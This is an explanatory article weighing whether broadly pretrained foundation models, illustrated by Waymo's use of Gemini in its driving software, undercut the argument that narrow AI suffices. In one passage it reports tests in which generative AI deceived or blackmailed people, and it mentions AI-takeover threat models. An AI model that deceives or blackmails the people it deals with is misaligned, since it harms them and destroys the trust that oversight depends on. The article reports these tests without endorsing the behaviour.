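# Broad pretraining and general agency: do foundation models undercut the case for narrow AI?

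## What is claimed when people say narrow AI would be enough?

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence used only within one task or domain, such as driving a car, predicting the shapes of proteins or forecasting the weather. Some people who fear more general systems propose using narrow AI instead. They argue that good single-purpose tools could provide most of the benefits people hope to get from AI, so nobody would have to build a *general agent*, meaning a system that pursues varied, open-ended goals over many steps by choosing and carrying out its own actions. Critics answer that developers in driving, medicine and forecasting have been setting aside systems built for a single task and starting instead from models trained on huge, varied datasets.

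The driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, show how the two sides can disagree about the same machine. The driving software has a single job, but part of it began with a general model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component for making sense of rare and complicated scenes, which the company trained "using Gemini", Google's family of general-purpose models, and then trained further on driving data. Waymo wanted Gemini's general knowledge. If a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, the lane beside it may be clear, and software that checked only for free space could carry on. The Gemini-based component can signal that the car should take another route or turn round.

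Since August 2026, some Waymo cars have also carried Gemini as a voice assistant, which adjusts the air conditioning and answers passengers' questions, such as those about the history of a monument. The driving software only drives, and according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026), the assistant runs "entirely independently" of it.

This car has a narrow use but was trained broadly, so whether it counts for or against narrow AI depends on whether its use or its training matters.

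### How a general model becomes a driving model

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers feed it examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust the parameters a little to reduce the error. They repeat this many times. Developers design and train a *task-specific system* for a single task, with no broader training beforehand.

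*Broad pretraining* adds an earlier stage, in which developers train a model on large and varied data before choosing a particular use for it. A language model is usually trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the error at that point is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Training lowers the average error over the whole collection. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the text already contains the answers. A model can only predict well across recipes, court judgments and accident reports by picking up a good deal of information about the world they describe.

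A *foundation model* is a model that developers pretrain broadly and then adapt to particular uses. The pretraining data may span one domain, such as many kinds of medical images, or human text and images in general. One way to adapt the model is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular use. The parameters start from their pretrained values instead of random ones, so the model needs far fewer examples of the new task. In *EMMA*, an early example from Waymo's own research, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) started with a language model that could also take in images. They trained it to turn raw camera data into a planned path for the car, the objects around it and the layout of the road.

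The resulting large models are too slow and bulky to run in a moving vehicle, so Waymo uses *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" model. A teacher's outputs can be more informative than a record of correct answers. If a human driver braked at a certain moment, the record shows only the braking, whereas a teacher might give braking a probability of 70 percent, changing lanes 25 percent and carrying on 5 percent, and the student can learn from all three numbers.

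The software at the end of this chain has one use, but it derives from a very general model. Developers choose how broadly to train a system and how broadly to deploy it at separate points, so it can be broad in one respect and narrow in the other.

### The sufficiency claim

The case for narrow AI, or the *sufficiency claim*, has three steps:

- N1: AI systems confined to one task or domain can deliver most of the benefits of AI.
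- N2: Such systems lack whatever makes general agents dangerous.
- N3: So people can have most of the benefits of AI without dangerous general agents.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and an early researcher in AI safety, held that most conceivable benefits were available from "domain expert AI". He made this claim when he could still say that he had no examples of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the range of a human mind. By his test, a system is domain specific if nobody can switch it to a different domain without redesigning it. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, cannot sort mail however often someone demonstrates the job, whereas an average person can become a cook, a driver or a babysitter with a little teaching.

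That test worked well for Deep Blue. It is harder to apply to a foundation model, which a developer can move to a new domain with some fine-tuning, or just different instructions, without redesigning it. Waymo's finished driving software would count as domain specific and Gemini would not, but the test doesn't cover whether developers may use a model like Gemini to build software like Waymo's.

On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy described the alternative to general superintelligence as picking a specific problem, such as protein folding, and training an advanced model to do only that job for a human user. He said this also means that "we don't train on all the data". By this standard, it is doubtful that a car that owes part of its skill to Gemini counts as narrow AI. He trusts narrow tools because engineers can test them. If a tool schedules flights, they can list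 the ways it might fail, such as choosing a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive, and check each one. Nobody can write such a list for a system that invents new physics.

This defence of N2 is hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's version of N1, because the benefits he has in mind are large. On another podcast, Triggernometry (2026), he spoke of a superintelligent AI that cures cancers, "one specific disease at a time". An AI that discovers a new treatment is more like the inventor of new physics than the flight scheduler, and engineers could not list its possible outputs in advance either. The safety argument then rests on the system working on one disease and a human deciding whether to use what it produces. Those limits may provide a good deal of protection, but of a different kind from exhaustive testing.

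The writer Karl von Wendt argues for N3 because he is pessimistic about alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match human ones. He suspects that no one can provably align a self-improving AGI, so he urges a shift toward "powerful narrow AI". He supports N1 by analogy with other technology. Cars do not fly and aircraft are no use for a trip to the supermarket, but together such specialised machines would look like magic to someone from the 17th century. He thinks self-driving cars, automated production and cures for most diseases are within reach in the same way. He bases N2 on the idea that a system such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, needs no model of the world that includes itself. He concedes more than most advocates do, including that an aligned superintelligence would be worth more than any collection of narrow systems and that building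 the collection may cost more. He also accepts that narrow systems could help people make weapons, or could combine into something that behaves like an AGI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, is less worried about extinction than about products that do not work. *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* summarises an essay he published in *The New York Times* in October 2025. He points to the errors of general chatbots and to a finding that 95 percent of companies running AI pilot studies saw little or no return, and asks the industry to concentrate on specialised tools "engineered for particular problems". He says only that AGI may be the wrong goal for now, whereas Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban. Marcus also makes a safety argument. In a passage from the *Times* essay that appears in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* (2025),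 he recalls tests in which generative AI deceived or blackmailed people, and writes that AlphaFold and the software in Waymo's cars will not do this because such specialised systems have far narrower "operating parameters".

A year earlier, Waymo (2024) had announced that its next models would combine its driving experience with the "world knowledge" of large language models. Marcus's point can still hold if "operating parameters" refers to what the system can do on the road. But if a tool counts as specialised only when engineers build it without a general model, he loses one of his two examples.

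Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, that "Tool AI" can yield almost everything humanity wants. His tools may be general, as long as they are not also both autonomous and highly capable, so a broad model that only answers questions would qualify. He argues that physics and medicine already have plenty of human experts, who need powerful instruments more than they need artificial colleagues. He admits that some cures would arrive later and considers this a real loss. He still favors waiting, because humanity could enjoy AGI later but could not undo a disastrous rush.

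These four writers agree on N3 but mean different kinds of system when they say narrow AI would be enough. The differences matter most for N2. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, recommends narrow tools wherever they are viable. It argues that their safety comes largely from how people build them, with bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs. A narrow tool made from a general model keeps the bounded task and measurable outputs but loses the defined data, because nobody can inspect everything that went into the general model. Some of the assurance of safety may therefore be lost.

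### The displacement objection

The reply from the success of foundation models, or the *displacement objection*, takes four steps:

- D1: Models with broad pretraining now beat task-specific systems, even at the single tasks for which people built those systems.
- D2: So anyone who wants a competitive tool needs general AI.
- D3: General AI is a general agent, or soon becomes one.
- D4: So people cannot have the benefits of AI without general agents.

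D1 draws on a short and much-quoted essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Chess researchers had tried to encode what strong players understand about the game, but in 1997 a machine relying on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Search also succeeded in Go some 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods beat programs with hand-coded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers have since replaced hand-designed edge detectors with neural networks.

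Sutton calls search and learning general *methods* because researchers can apply them to many problems, one at a time if they like. This is easy to misread as a prediction of ChatGPT. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, relied on search, and Yampolskiy uses it as an example of a system that can do nothing but play chess. Someone could accept the whole essay and still build narrow AI, as long as the systems relied on learning and computation instead of hand-written rules.

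Sutton's lesson supports D1 only if one adds that the best way to spend computation on a task is to train first on data from far outside it. That may well be true, but it needs its own evidence. Later readers tend to add it without saying so. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* explains scaling as making models larger and training them on more data. *The Case for Artificial Manifold Intelligence*, which proposes an ecosystem of specialist models in place of one AGI, treats Sutton's lesson as the strongest theoretical objection to its own plan.

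The full chain from D1 to D4 is more often implied than argued, and writers usually state only one or two of its steps. *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports the result in its title and calls it unsurprising. It adds that the more general version of the point is a big reason why many proposals to Emergent Ventures, a grant programme, are quickly rejected. The post combines D1 with a practical form of D2, that specialised tools should not be funded because a general model will overtake them, and does not discuss agents.

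The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it, reaches a conclusion close to D3 by a different argument. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* imagines a model that learns only medical facts, which a weaker AI has first extracted from research papers to leave out human psychology and computer programming. MIRI predicts that even this model would become generally smarter if developers kept making it better at medicine, because medical facts depend on a larger world and general intelligence helps solve some medical problems. This argument doesn't rely on broad pretraining, since the model's data is deliberately narrow. If MIRI is right, the problem for N2 comes from how far developers push a system, and would arise even if D1 were false. MIRI also allows that cures for cancer might come before the first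 warning signs, though it considers any such project extremely dangerous and would rather nobody tried.

D2 also has a weak spot in the word "needs". *Is there a sound argument for generality in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the claim that competition forces companies to build general systems from the claim that generality emerges as developers scale up their models. Neither claim is that a particular tool needs general AI. Yampolskiy's explanation is closer to the first. He told Triggernometry that laboratories pursue general AI for money and power, since a system that could replace human labour might be worth some $10 trillion a year. To the extent that he is right, the spread of general models is better evidence of what investors want than of what it takes to drive a car or read a scan.

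### What "general" means from step to step

The objection looks like a single argument partly because it uses the word "general" in three senses. In D1, the word describes the data a model was trained on. In D2, it describes the range of uses people can put the model to. In D3, it describes the behavior of a system that pursues open-ended goals and chooses its own steps toward them. Waymo's driving software was developed partly from models with general training, but it has only one use. It has a good deal of *autonomy*, since it drives without a person approving each turn, but it has a fixed goal, which is to get a passenger to an address.

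Standard definitions make the shift from an adaptable model to an agent easy to miss. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines general-purpose AI as systems that can perform, or that people can adapt to perform, a wide range of tasks, and explicitly includes agents that plan and act on their own. That breadth is sensible in a document that has to cover the risks of both. But it lets someone show that a good medical tool needs general-purpose AI, meaning an adaptable model, and then conclude that it needs general-purpose AI, meaning an agent.

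The LessWrong essay draws a related distinction between two imaginary systems. One has 1,000 separate capabilities and no transfer between them. The other has 100, but can extend each to slightly unfamiliar problems, and perhaps from there to even less familiar ones. Only the second is general in a way that might lead to self-improvement, though the first could satisfy most customers. Real foundation models presumably lie between the two, since transfer between kinds of data is much of the reason for pretraining them.

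There is also a serious argument that the different senses of "general" are connected. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo, an AI researcher, suggests that picking up a new task from a couple of demonstrations and acting coherently over days, weeks or months, both of which people call generality, have a common source. A system in a narrow domain can rely on memorised rules of thumb. When environments vary widely, data are scarce or a task goes on for a long time, memorising is not enough, and the system has to generalise from limited experience. If Ngo is right, and if broad pretraining works because it builds that capacity, then the model that helps a car to deal with a burning vehicle already contains part of what a general agent would need. D3 then depends on how large that part is, and on how much a developer would still have to add in goals, tools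 and permission to act.

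## How does a broadly trained model differ from a general agent?

To say how much a developer would have to add to a broadly trained model to get a general agent, it helps to describe AI systems by four properties:

- breadth of training data, or how varied the material was that developers used to train the system
- breadth of competence, or how many kinds of task the system can do well
- breadth of actions and goals, or what the deployed system is able to do and what people can ask it to achieve
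- autonomy, or how much it does without a person approving each step

A general agent is broad in competence, actions and goals, and has a lot of autonomy. Broad pretraining guarantees only the breadth of data.

Each property can change while the others stay the same. For example, two driverless taxis could do the same job on the same streets and differ only in their training data. One team might train its software on driving records alone, while the other starts from a model trained on text and images, as Waymo did for part of its system.

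Competence can also change while the data stays fixed. A very large network will usually manage some tasks that a small one trained on the same text cannot, such as writing a working program. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that GPT-4's developers trained it only to generate text accurately, and it acquired many abilities they had not predicted. He therefore rejects the idea that language models are narrow because they only predict words.

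An agent's range of actions is also separate from its degree of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs all day in the background with nobody watching. It is highly autonomous even though it can do very little. Another agent might browse the web, write documents and run code, yet stop to ask its user before going further.

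They also vary the user's role while keeping the agent's model, tools, computer and request the same. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At the lowest of five levels, the user plans the work while the agent suggests searches and completes lines of code. One level up, the user and agent divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At the middle level, the agent plans and does most of the work, consulting the user about direction. At the highest, the user only observes.

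Regulators can act on either property. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns regulated industries, describes rules that limit which data and systems an agent may access and rules that reserve certain decisions for people. A bank could apply both kinds of rules to a very general model without retraining it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) draws the same distinction in analysing how AI might cause a catastrophe. It says that autonomy, memory and access to resources "cannot be inferred from the generality of the model alone", because they depend on the whole deployed system. For example, a model with read-only access to a database cannot alter the records directly, however well it could describe the change. It might still do harm through the people or programs that act on its output.

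### Predicting and acting have different objectives

Pretraining reduces a model's prediction error. For a whole text with the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, this error, or loss, is

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave token t, given all the tokens before it, and Σ means the sum over all tokens in the text. Suppose the model gave the words of a three-word sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the losses are about 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, for a total of about 3.22. Most of this loss comes from the second word, which the model rated unlikely, so training has the most to correct there.

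In pretraining, the model predicts text that has already been written, and its predictions don't change that text. If it is badly wrong about the fifth word, it still receives the true fifth word before it predicts the sixth. Predicting one word badly therefore can't make later words easier to predict.

An agent's objective concerns what happens as a result of its actions. In reinforcement learning, the system receives an observation at each step, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number measuring how well it is doing. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in light of everything observed and done so far. The aim is to find a policy with a high *expected return*:

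J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

The rewards are r₁ to rₙ, and E is the average over all the ways events could turn out if the system followed π. Each action can change later observations and the rewards still available, so a good policy may choose an action with a poor reward now if it leads to better ones later.

A system trained to predict what people do and one trained to choose the best action can favour different options, even if both learn from the same records. Suppose 80 of every 100 drivers leaving a station take a shortcut. It takes 10 minutes when it is clear, which is 70 percent of the time, and 30 minutes when it is blocked, so it averages 16 minutes. The main road always takes 14 minutes. A model trained to predict what drivers do should give the shortcut a probability of 0.8, but a system trained to minimise the average journey time should take the main road.

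Finished general models fall partly on both sides of this contrast. Aguirre explains that developers first train them to predict tokens and then refine them with reinforcement learning, so they have had some training for reward. This leaves open whether either stage gives a model goals that it would pursue by itself.

### How a predictor becomes a policy

A predictor and a policy have the same mathematical form, since both take in a history and return probabilities for what comes next. A developer can therefore turn a language model into a policy without changing its parameters, by treating some of its output as commands. This requires a *scaffold*, the software around a model that runs it in a loop and gives it memory, tools and permissions.

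Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program. The scaffold puts the request into the model's input, and the model produces text that includes a command to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs the tests and adds the resulting error message to the input. The model then produces a likely continuation, perhaps a change to one of the files, and the scaffold makes that change and runs the tests again. This continues until the tests pass or the agent reaches a limit on time or money. The model's outputs now affect its later inputs, as an agent's actions do, even if nobody trained it to maximise a return on this task.

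Feeding a predictor its own actions can cause a kind of error that does not arise when it predicts someone else's text. Suppose a model has learned from medical records in which doctors prescribed antibiotics to 90 percent of patients with a bacterial infection and 10 percent of those with a viral one. If the two infections are equally common, a doctor's prescription for antibiotics should raise the probability of a bacterial infection from 50 to 90 percent, because the doctor probably had evidence of one. But if the model issued the prescription without examining the patient, the probability should stay at 50 percent. A model that treats its own prescription as a doctor's will raise the probability to 90 percent without any new evidence about the patient.

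*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) proposes a remedy. The controller keeps a weighted mixture of candidate systems and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. It treats its own past actions as interventions, meaning variables it set itself, so only the observations that follow them count as evidence. Turning a good predictor into a good policy can therefore take more than connecting it to tools.

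The loop also changes what engineers can check in advance. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that agents differ from earlier automated systems mainly in when their course of action is determined. An automated trading system follows a strategy that analysts specified before it started. An agent based on a foundation model uses a goal, its memory and what it observes to work out its course of action while it runs. Engineers can inspect a fixed strategy before using it, but with an agent they can inspect only the system that will generate the strategies. Yampolskiy draws a similar contrast between a flight scheduler and an inventor of new physics, but he locates the problem in how much the system can do, while Foster locates it in how the system runs.

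### Which of these systems are agents?

Definitions of agency differ most on the two kinds of system that matter here, a car with a single job and a general model that only answers questions.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test for agency. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90 percent of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. But a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will not adjust if the pipe gets wider.

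A thermostat fails this test on its own. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the finished policy, whose parameters no longer change, generally is not. They also warn that the result can depend on which variables the modeller includes. People may therefore disagree about whether a driverless car is an agent partly because they disagree about whether to count the company that retrains it as part of the system.

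Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adapt this definition into three conditions for what they call functional agency. The system has to generate actions toward an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behavior when that relationship changes. A self-driving car qualifies because it steers and brakes according to its estimate of the situation, models how steering and braking affect its position and speed, and adjusts to road conditions. Its agency is limited to means, since it chooses how to reach an address that the passenger has chosen.

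They rate language models lower than the car on the second condition because they think a language model has learned only which responses go with which prompts, whereas the car's model covers what would happen if the car intervened. Their ratings therefore make a narrow system more of an agent than a general one. The low rating for language models rests partly on 2023 studies of causal reasoning and may not hold for late-2026 models.

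In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) reach the opposite conclusion and rank large models as the most agentic kind of AI so far. Their conditions for agency are interaction with an environment, autonomy, adaptability and goal-directed behavior. But they count it as autonomy when a model writes an answer without step-by-step guidance, and they include systems that split a job into subtasks and carry them out in turn. Foster holds that a language model with no memory between uses is not an agent at all. On Foster's account, some of what Wissuchek and Zschech credit to the model would belong to the scaffold.

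It may be more useful to rate systems on several dimensions than to ask whether each one is a general agent. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are, so controlling a simulated world counts for less than controlling a physical one. A Waymo car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5, used only for chat, on autonomy (4 to 2), efficacy (4 to 2) and goal complexity (4 to 3), but lower on generality (2 to 3). They add that the same foundation model may have a very different profile with a different scaffold or in a different environment. None of the four ratings measures the breadth of the training data.

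### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and defines intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. He reserves "AGI" for systems with high levels of all three. In March 2025, he considered that combination unique to humans.

*Keep the Future Human* uses the same three properties (autonomy, generality and capability) to rank the danger of other systems. The least worrying systems have only one. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, and AlphaGo, the program that plays Go, is highly capable but narrow and easy to control. Systems with two of the properties are more widely useful but riskier, and would take a major effort to manage. Systems with all three rank highest, and these are the AGI that the paper proposes to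 postpone.

A driverless taxi seems to belong in the middle group, since it is autonomous and very competent but not general. Building it from Gemini would not move it into the most dangerous group, because the ranking depends on the finished system. Aguirre's proposed limits on computing power could still affect how developers make such a car.

### Six systems on the four properties

The table describes each system as people would typically deploy it. The entries are rough and could differ for another version of the same product.

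| System | Training data | Competence | Actions and goals | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | Narrow: past auctions, or none if it follows written rules | One task | Places bids within a budget | High during an auction |
| AlphaFold | One domain: protein sequences and structures | Predicting molecular structures | Outputs a structure | Low: a researcher decides what to do with it |
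| Robotaxi | Driving data, in some cases with a broadly pretrained model as a starting point | Driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates to reach an address | High within its service area |
| Weather model | One domain: past weather around the world | Forecasting | Outputs a forecast | High if it runs on a schedule, but it does only one thing |
| General model answering a doctor's question | Broad | Broad | Writes an answer | Low: the doctor decides what to do |
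| Coding agent | Broad | Broad | Edits files and runs programs toward goals that a user sets | Medium to high, depending on its permissions |

In these examples, broader training doesn't go with greater autonomy. The general model that advises the doctor has broader training than the robotaxi but far less autonomy. Autonomy also means little when a system has a narrow range of actions. A weather model that publishes a forecast every few hours without anyone approving it resembles the calculator agent that Feng and colleagues describe.

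The combinations in the table may not last, because competence and agency may be linked in practice. According to Aguirre, general systems had mostly remained assistants partly by design, but largely because they were not good enough for people to trust them with complicated actions. Small errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 54 percent of the time (0.97²⁰). At 99.9 percent per step, the figure rises to 98 percent. A gain of a few percentage points per step can therefore turn a model that people consult into one they leave to work alone. In October 2026, Foster described a growing number of deployed systems that persist over time and start actions themselves.

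Researchers disagree about how closely an agent's autonomy is tied to its capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, contrasts Feng and colleagues, who treat autonomy as a design choice, with an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy arrive as general capability advances. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) takes a position in between. It recommends that an agent's ability inform but not determine how much autonomy it gets, and sets a maximum level of autonomy for each level of ability. Under such a scheme, an operator may give a more capable model more autonomy but does not have to, though competition could push operators toward the maximum.

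The table also doesn't show how similar some of the rows are. The model that answers the doctor and the model inside the coding agent could be the same one. A developer mainly has to add a scaffold and permissions to move from the first use to the second, whereas turning AlphaFold into a coding agent would require training what would amount to a new model. This gives D3 some support, since a tool built on a general model is closer to being a general agent than a task-specific system is. Aguirre estimated a 90 percent chance that AI would reach human-level agency by combining existing methods with other known techniques, and only a 5 percent chance that it would get there through scale alone. If he is right, broad pretraining leaves out a large part of what makes an agent, but developers already know how to add it.

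## What has broad pretraining changed in self-driving cars?

Engineers used to build self-driving software as a chain of separate modules. One detected the objects around the car, another predicted where they would go next, and another planned a path between them. Some modules had even smaller jobs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a post from August 2026, mentions one that detected pedestrians and one that detected when a light turned green.

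This design made faults easier to trace, because engineers could test each module alone, but information could be lost between modules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, from December 2025, explains that a programmer had to decide in advance how to represent each object. The entry for a vehicle might include its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. If the cameras showed a pedestrian looking at a phone but the pedestrian's entry had no place for that, the information never reached the planner.

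Other researchers trained a single network to turn sensor data into driving decisions, which they call end-to-end training. The network could then learn which details mattered. But Hwang and colleagues note that these systems often learned from limited driving data and coped poorly with rare or new situations. A model already trained on text and images from across the internet seemed like a way to make up for the limited driving data.

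### EMMA, a general model that learned to drive

In October 2024, Hwang and colleagues tested the idea with EMMA, a Waymo research model built from a small version of Gemini. The model received images from cameras around the car, an instruction such as "go straight", and the car's recent positions written out as numbers. Its output was text listing the positions the car should move to next. An output beginning "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01" meant that the car should be 0.83 metres ahead of its starting position after 0.2 seconds and 1.72 metres ahead after 0.4 seconds. Nobody had to label the training data for this task, because each recorded drive already showed where the car went next.

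One of their experiments comes close to isolating what Gemini contributed. They trained the same network twice on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 20-second driving scenes, starting once from random parameters and once from Gemini's. Each version had to predict the car's position one, two and three seconds ahead. The average distance between the predicted and real positions was 0.37 metres with the random start and 0.32 metres with Gemini's parameters, so the general pretraining reduced the error by five centimetres, or about 14 percent.

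That gain is hard to interpret, because a far simpler network that used only the car's own recent motion scored 0.35 metres. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that software can solve many nuScenes scenes just by extending the car's existing path. If general knowledge helps mainly with strange scenes, a test made up mostly of ordinary ones will understate its value.

Waymo's internal planning benchmark looked further ahead and compared EMMA with improved versions of two models built for predicting motion, MotionLM and Wayformer.

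| Model | How Waymo prepared it | Error at the 5-second horizon |
|---|---|---|
| MotionLM | Built for predicting motion | 0.70 m |
| Wayformer | Built for predicting motion | 0.63 m |
| EMMA | Gemini, then fine-tuning on driving data | 0.68 m |
| EMMA+ | Gemini, then a far larger set of driving data before fine-tuning | 0.61 m |
| EMMA+ with reasoning | As above, but the model writes out its reasons before choosing a path | 0.54 m |

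Gemini's general knowledge was not enough for EMMA to beat Wayformer. EMMA did so only after Waymo added 24 million driving scenarios from about 200,000 hours on the road. MotionLM had the advantage of object positions and road maps that Waymo had prepared using lidar (laser distance measurement) and human labelling, while EMMA had only camera images and the car's own history. But the older models apparently did not have the extra driving data. The table is therefore better evidence for combining general and driving data than for using general data alone.

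EMMA also benefited from learning several driving tasks together. When Hwang and colleagues trained one model to plan paths, detect objects and map lanes, it detected objects 5.5 percent better than a model trained only for detection. The gain in planning was 1.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so it may have been due to chance.

The limits listed in the EMMA paper explain why Waymo did not just put the model in a car. EMMA could process at most four frames of video, so it had almost no memory of what had happened on the road. It could not use lidar or radar. Its written reasons usually agreed with the path it chose, but nothing guaranteed that they would. Even a stripped-down version that skipped the reasoning produced only three plans a second, and a car at 65 miles an hour travels nearly ten metres between plans. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, later told Understanding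 AI that this kind of design makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

### How the present system uses Gemini

The system Waymo described in December 2025 keeps a component trained with Gemini but adds a faster one alongside it. The burning-vehicle example shows what each component does.

The faster component, the *sensor fusion encoder*, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to determine what is around the car and exactly where. In this case, it could detect a stationary vehicle in one lane and free space in the next.

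The slower component, trained with Gemini, is a *vision-language model*, which handles both images and text. Few driving records include a vehicle on fire, but the internet has many pictures of fires and accounts of what people do near them. This component can therefore warn against taking the free lane.

A third component, the *world decoder*, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate possible paths for the car. According to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), the vision-language model passes on its results as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode meaning, so it doesn't have to put the warning into words first.

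Waymo trains the three components together. When the decoder makes a poor prediction, training adjusts both the decoder and the two components that feed it, so those two learn to supply what the decoder can use. This is end-to-end training, even though engineers can inspect the components separately.

Waymo adapts the full model into three large teachers: a driver, a simulator that creates virtual traffic, and a critic that looks for bad driving. It then distills each teacher into a smaller student. The student driver has the same general structure as the full model and improves by reinforcement learning in the simulator.

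In the car, a separate validation layer checks every path the student model proposes. Waymo describes this layer as an AI-based system that tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo says it added the layer because it is hard to tell how a purely end-to-end network reaches its decisions.

In August 2026, Waymo was still against giving the general model direct control. The same post says that vision-language models are good at high-level reasoning but "too slow for real-time control" and lack enough spatial awareness on their own. Waymo's hardware reflects these limits. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company designed a chip especially for the sensor fusion encoder and uses the vision-language model only for tasks that can tolerate delay.

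Waymo now prefers "fewer, high-capacity, specialized foundation models" to its old collection of modules. These models have largely replaced hand-designed modules in driving, much as hand-designed methods were replaced in Sutton's examples from chess and speech, but they are still specialised because Waymo builds them for driving. Neither of Waymo's posts includes figures for the cars' performance without Gemini's contribution, so the best measurement here is still EMMA's five centimetres, which comes from an older design and an easy test.

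### A simulator that has seen more than roads

General pretraining also helps Waymo test its cars in simulation. According to Waymo, most companies in the industry train their driving simulators only on what their own vehicles have recorded. A simulator trained that way has little data on situations the fleet has never encountered.

The *Waymo World Model* starts instead from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images, the kind of data its driving software would get from a real car. Engineers can then describe a scene in words, rearrange the road or other traffic, or change what the car did in a recorded drive and see what would have followed. Waymo's examples include scenes with a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed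 as a T-rex.

Here, the general model creates simulated experience from which a narrower system learns to drive. The general model is too slow to drive the car itself, but its speed matters much less when it only generates training data. The value of that data depends on how realistically the simulated elephant behaves, which is difficult to check for events that nobody has recorded.

### Tesla and Wayve

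Waymo's rivals have also abandoned hand-built modules. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end network. Wayve trains one foundation model for all of driving and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities. Both companies expect simple designs to win as they are scaled up, an expectation that Understanding AI connects with the Bitter Lesson. Waymo expects its combination of components to be faster and more accurate.

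The same article suggests that the differences are probably smaller than the companies' marketing implies. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", which sounds a little like Waymo's fast component. Wayve's foundation model may also be broad only in the range of driving data it was trained on. The move to end-to-end training, which all three companies have made, is therefore weaker evidence for D1 than Waymo's use of Gemini.

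### The safety record

The latest safety figures are Waymo's own and cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95 percent rarer. The reduction varied widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

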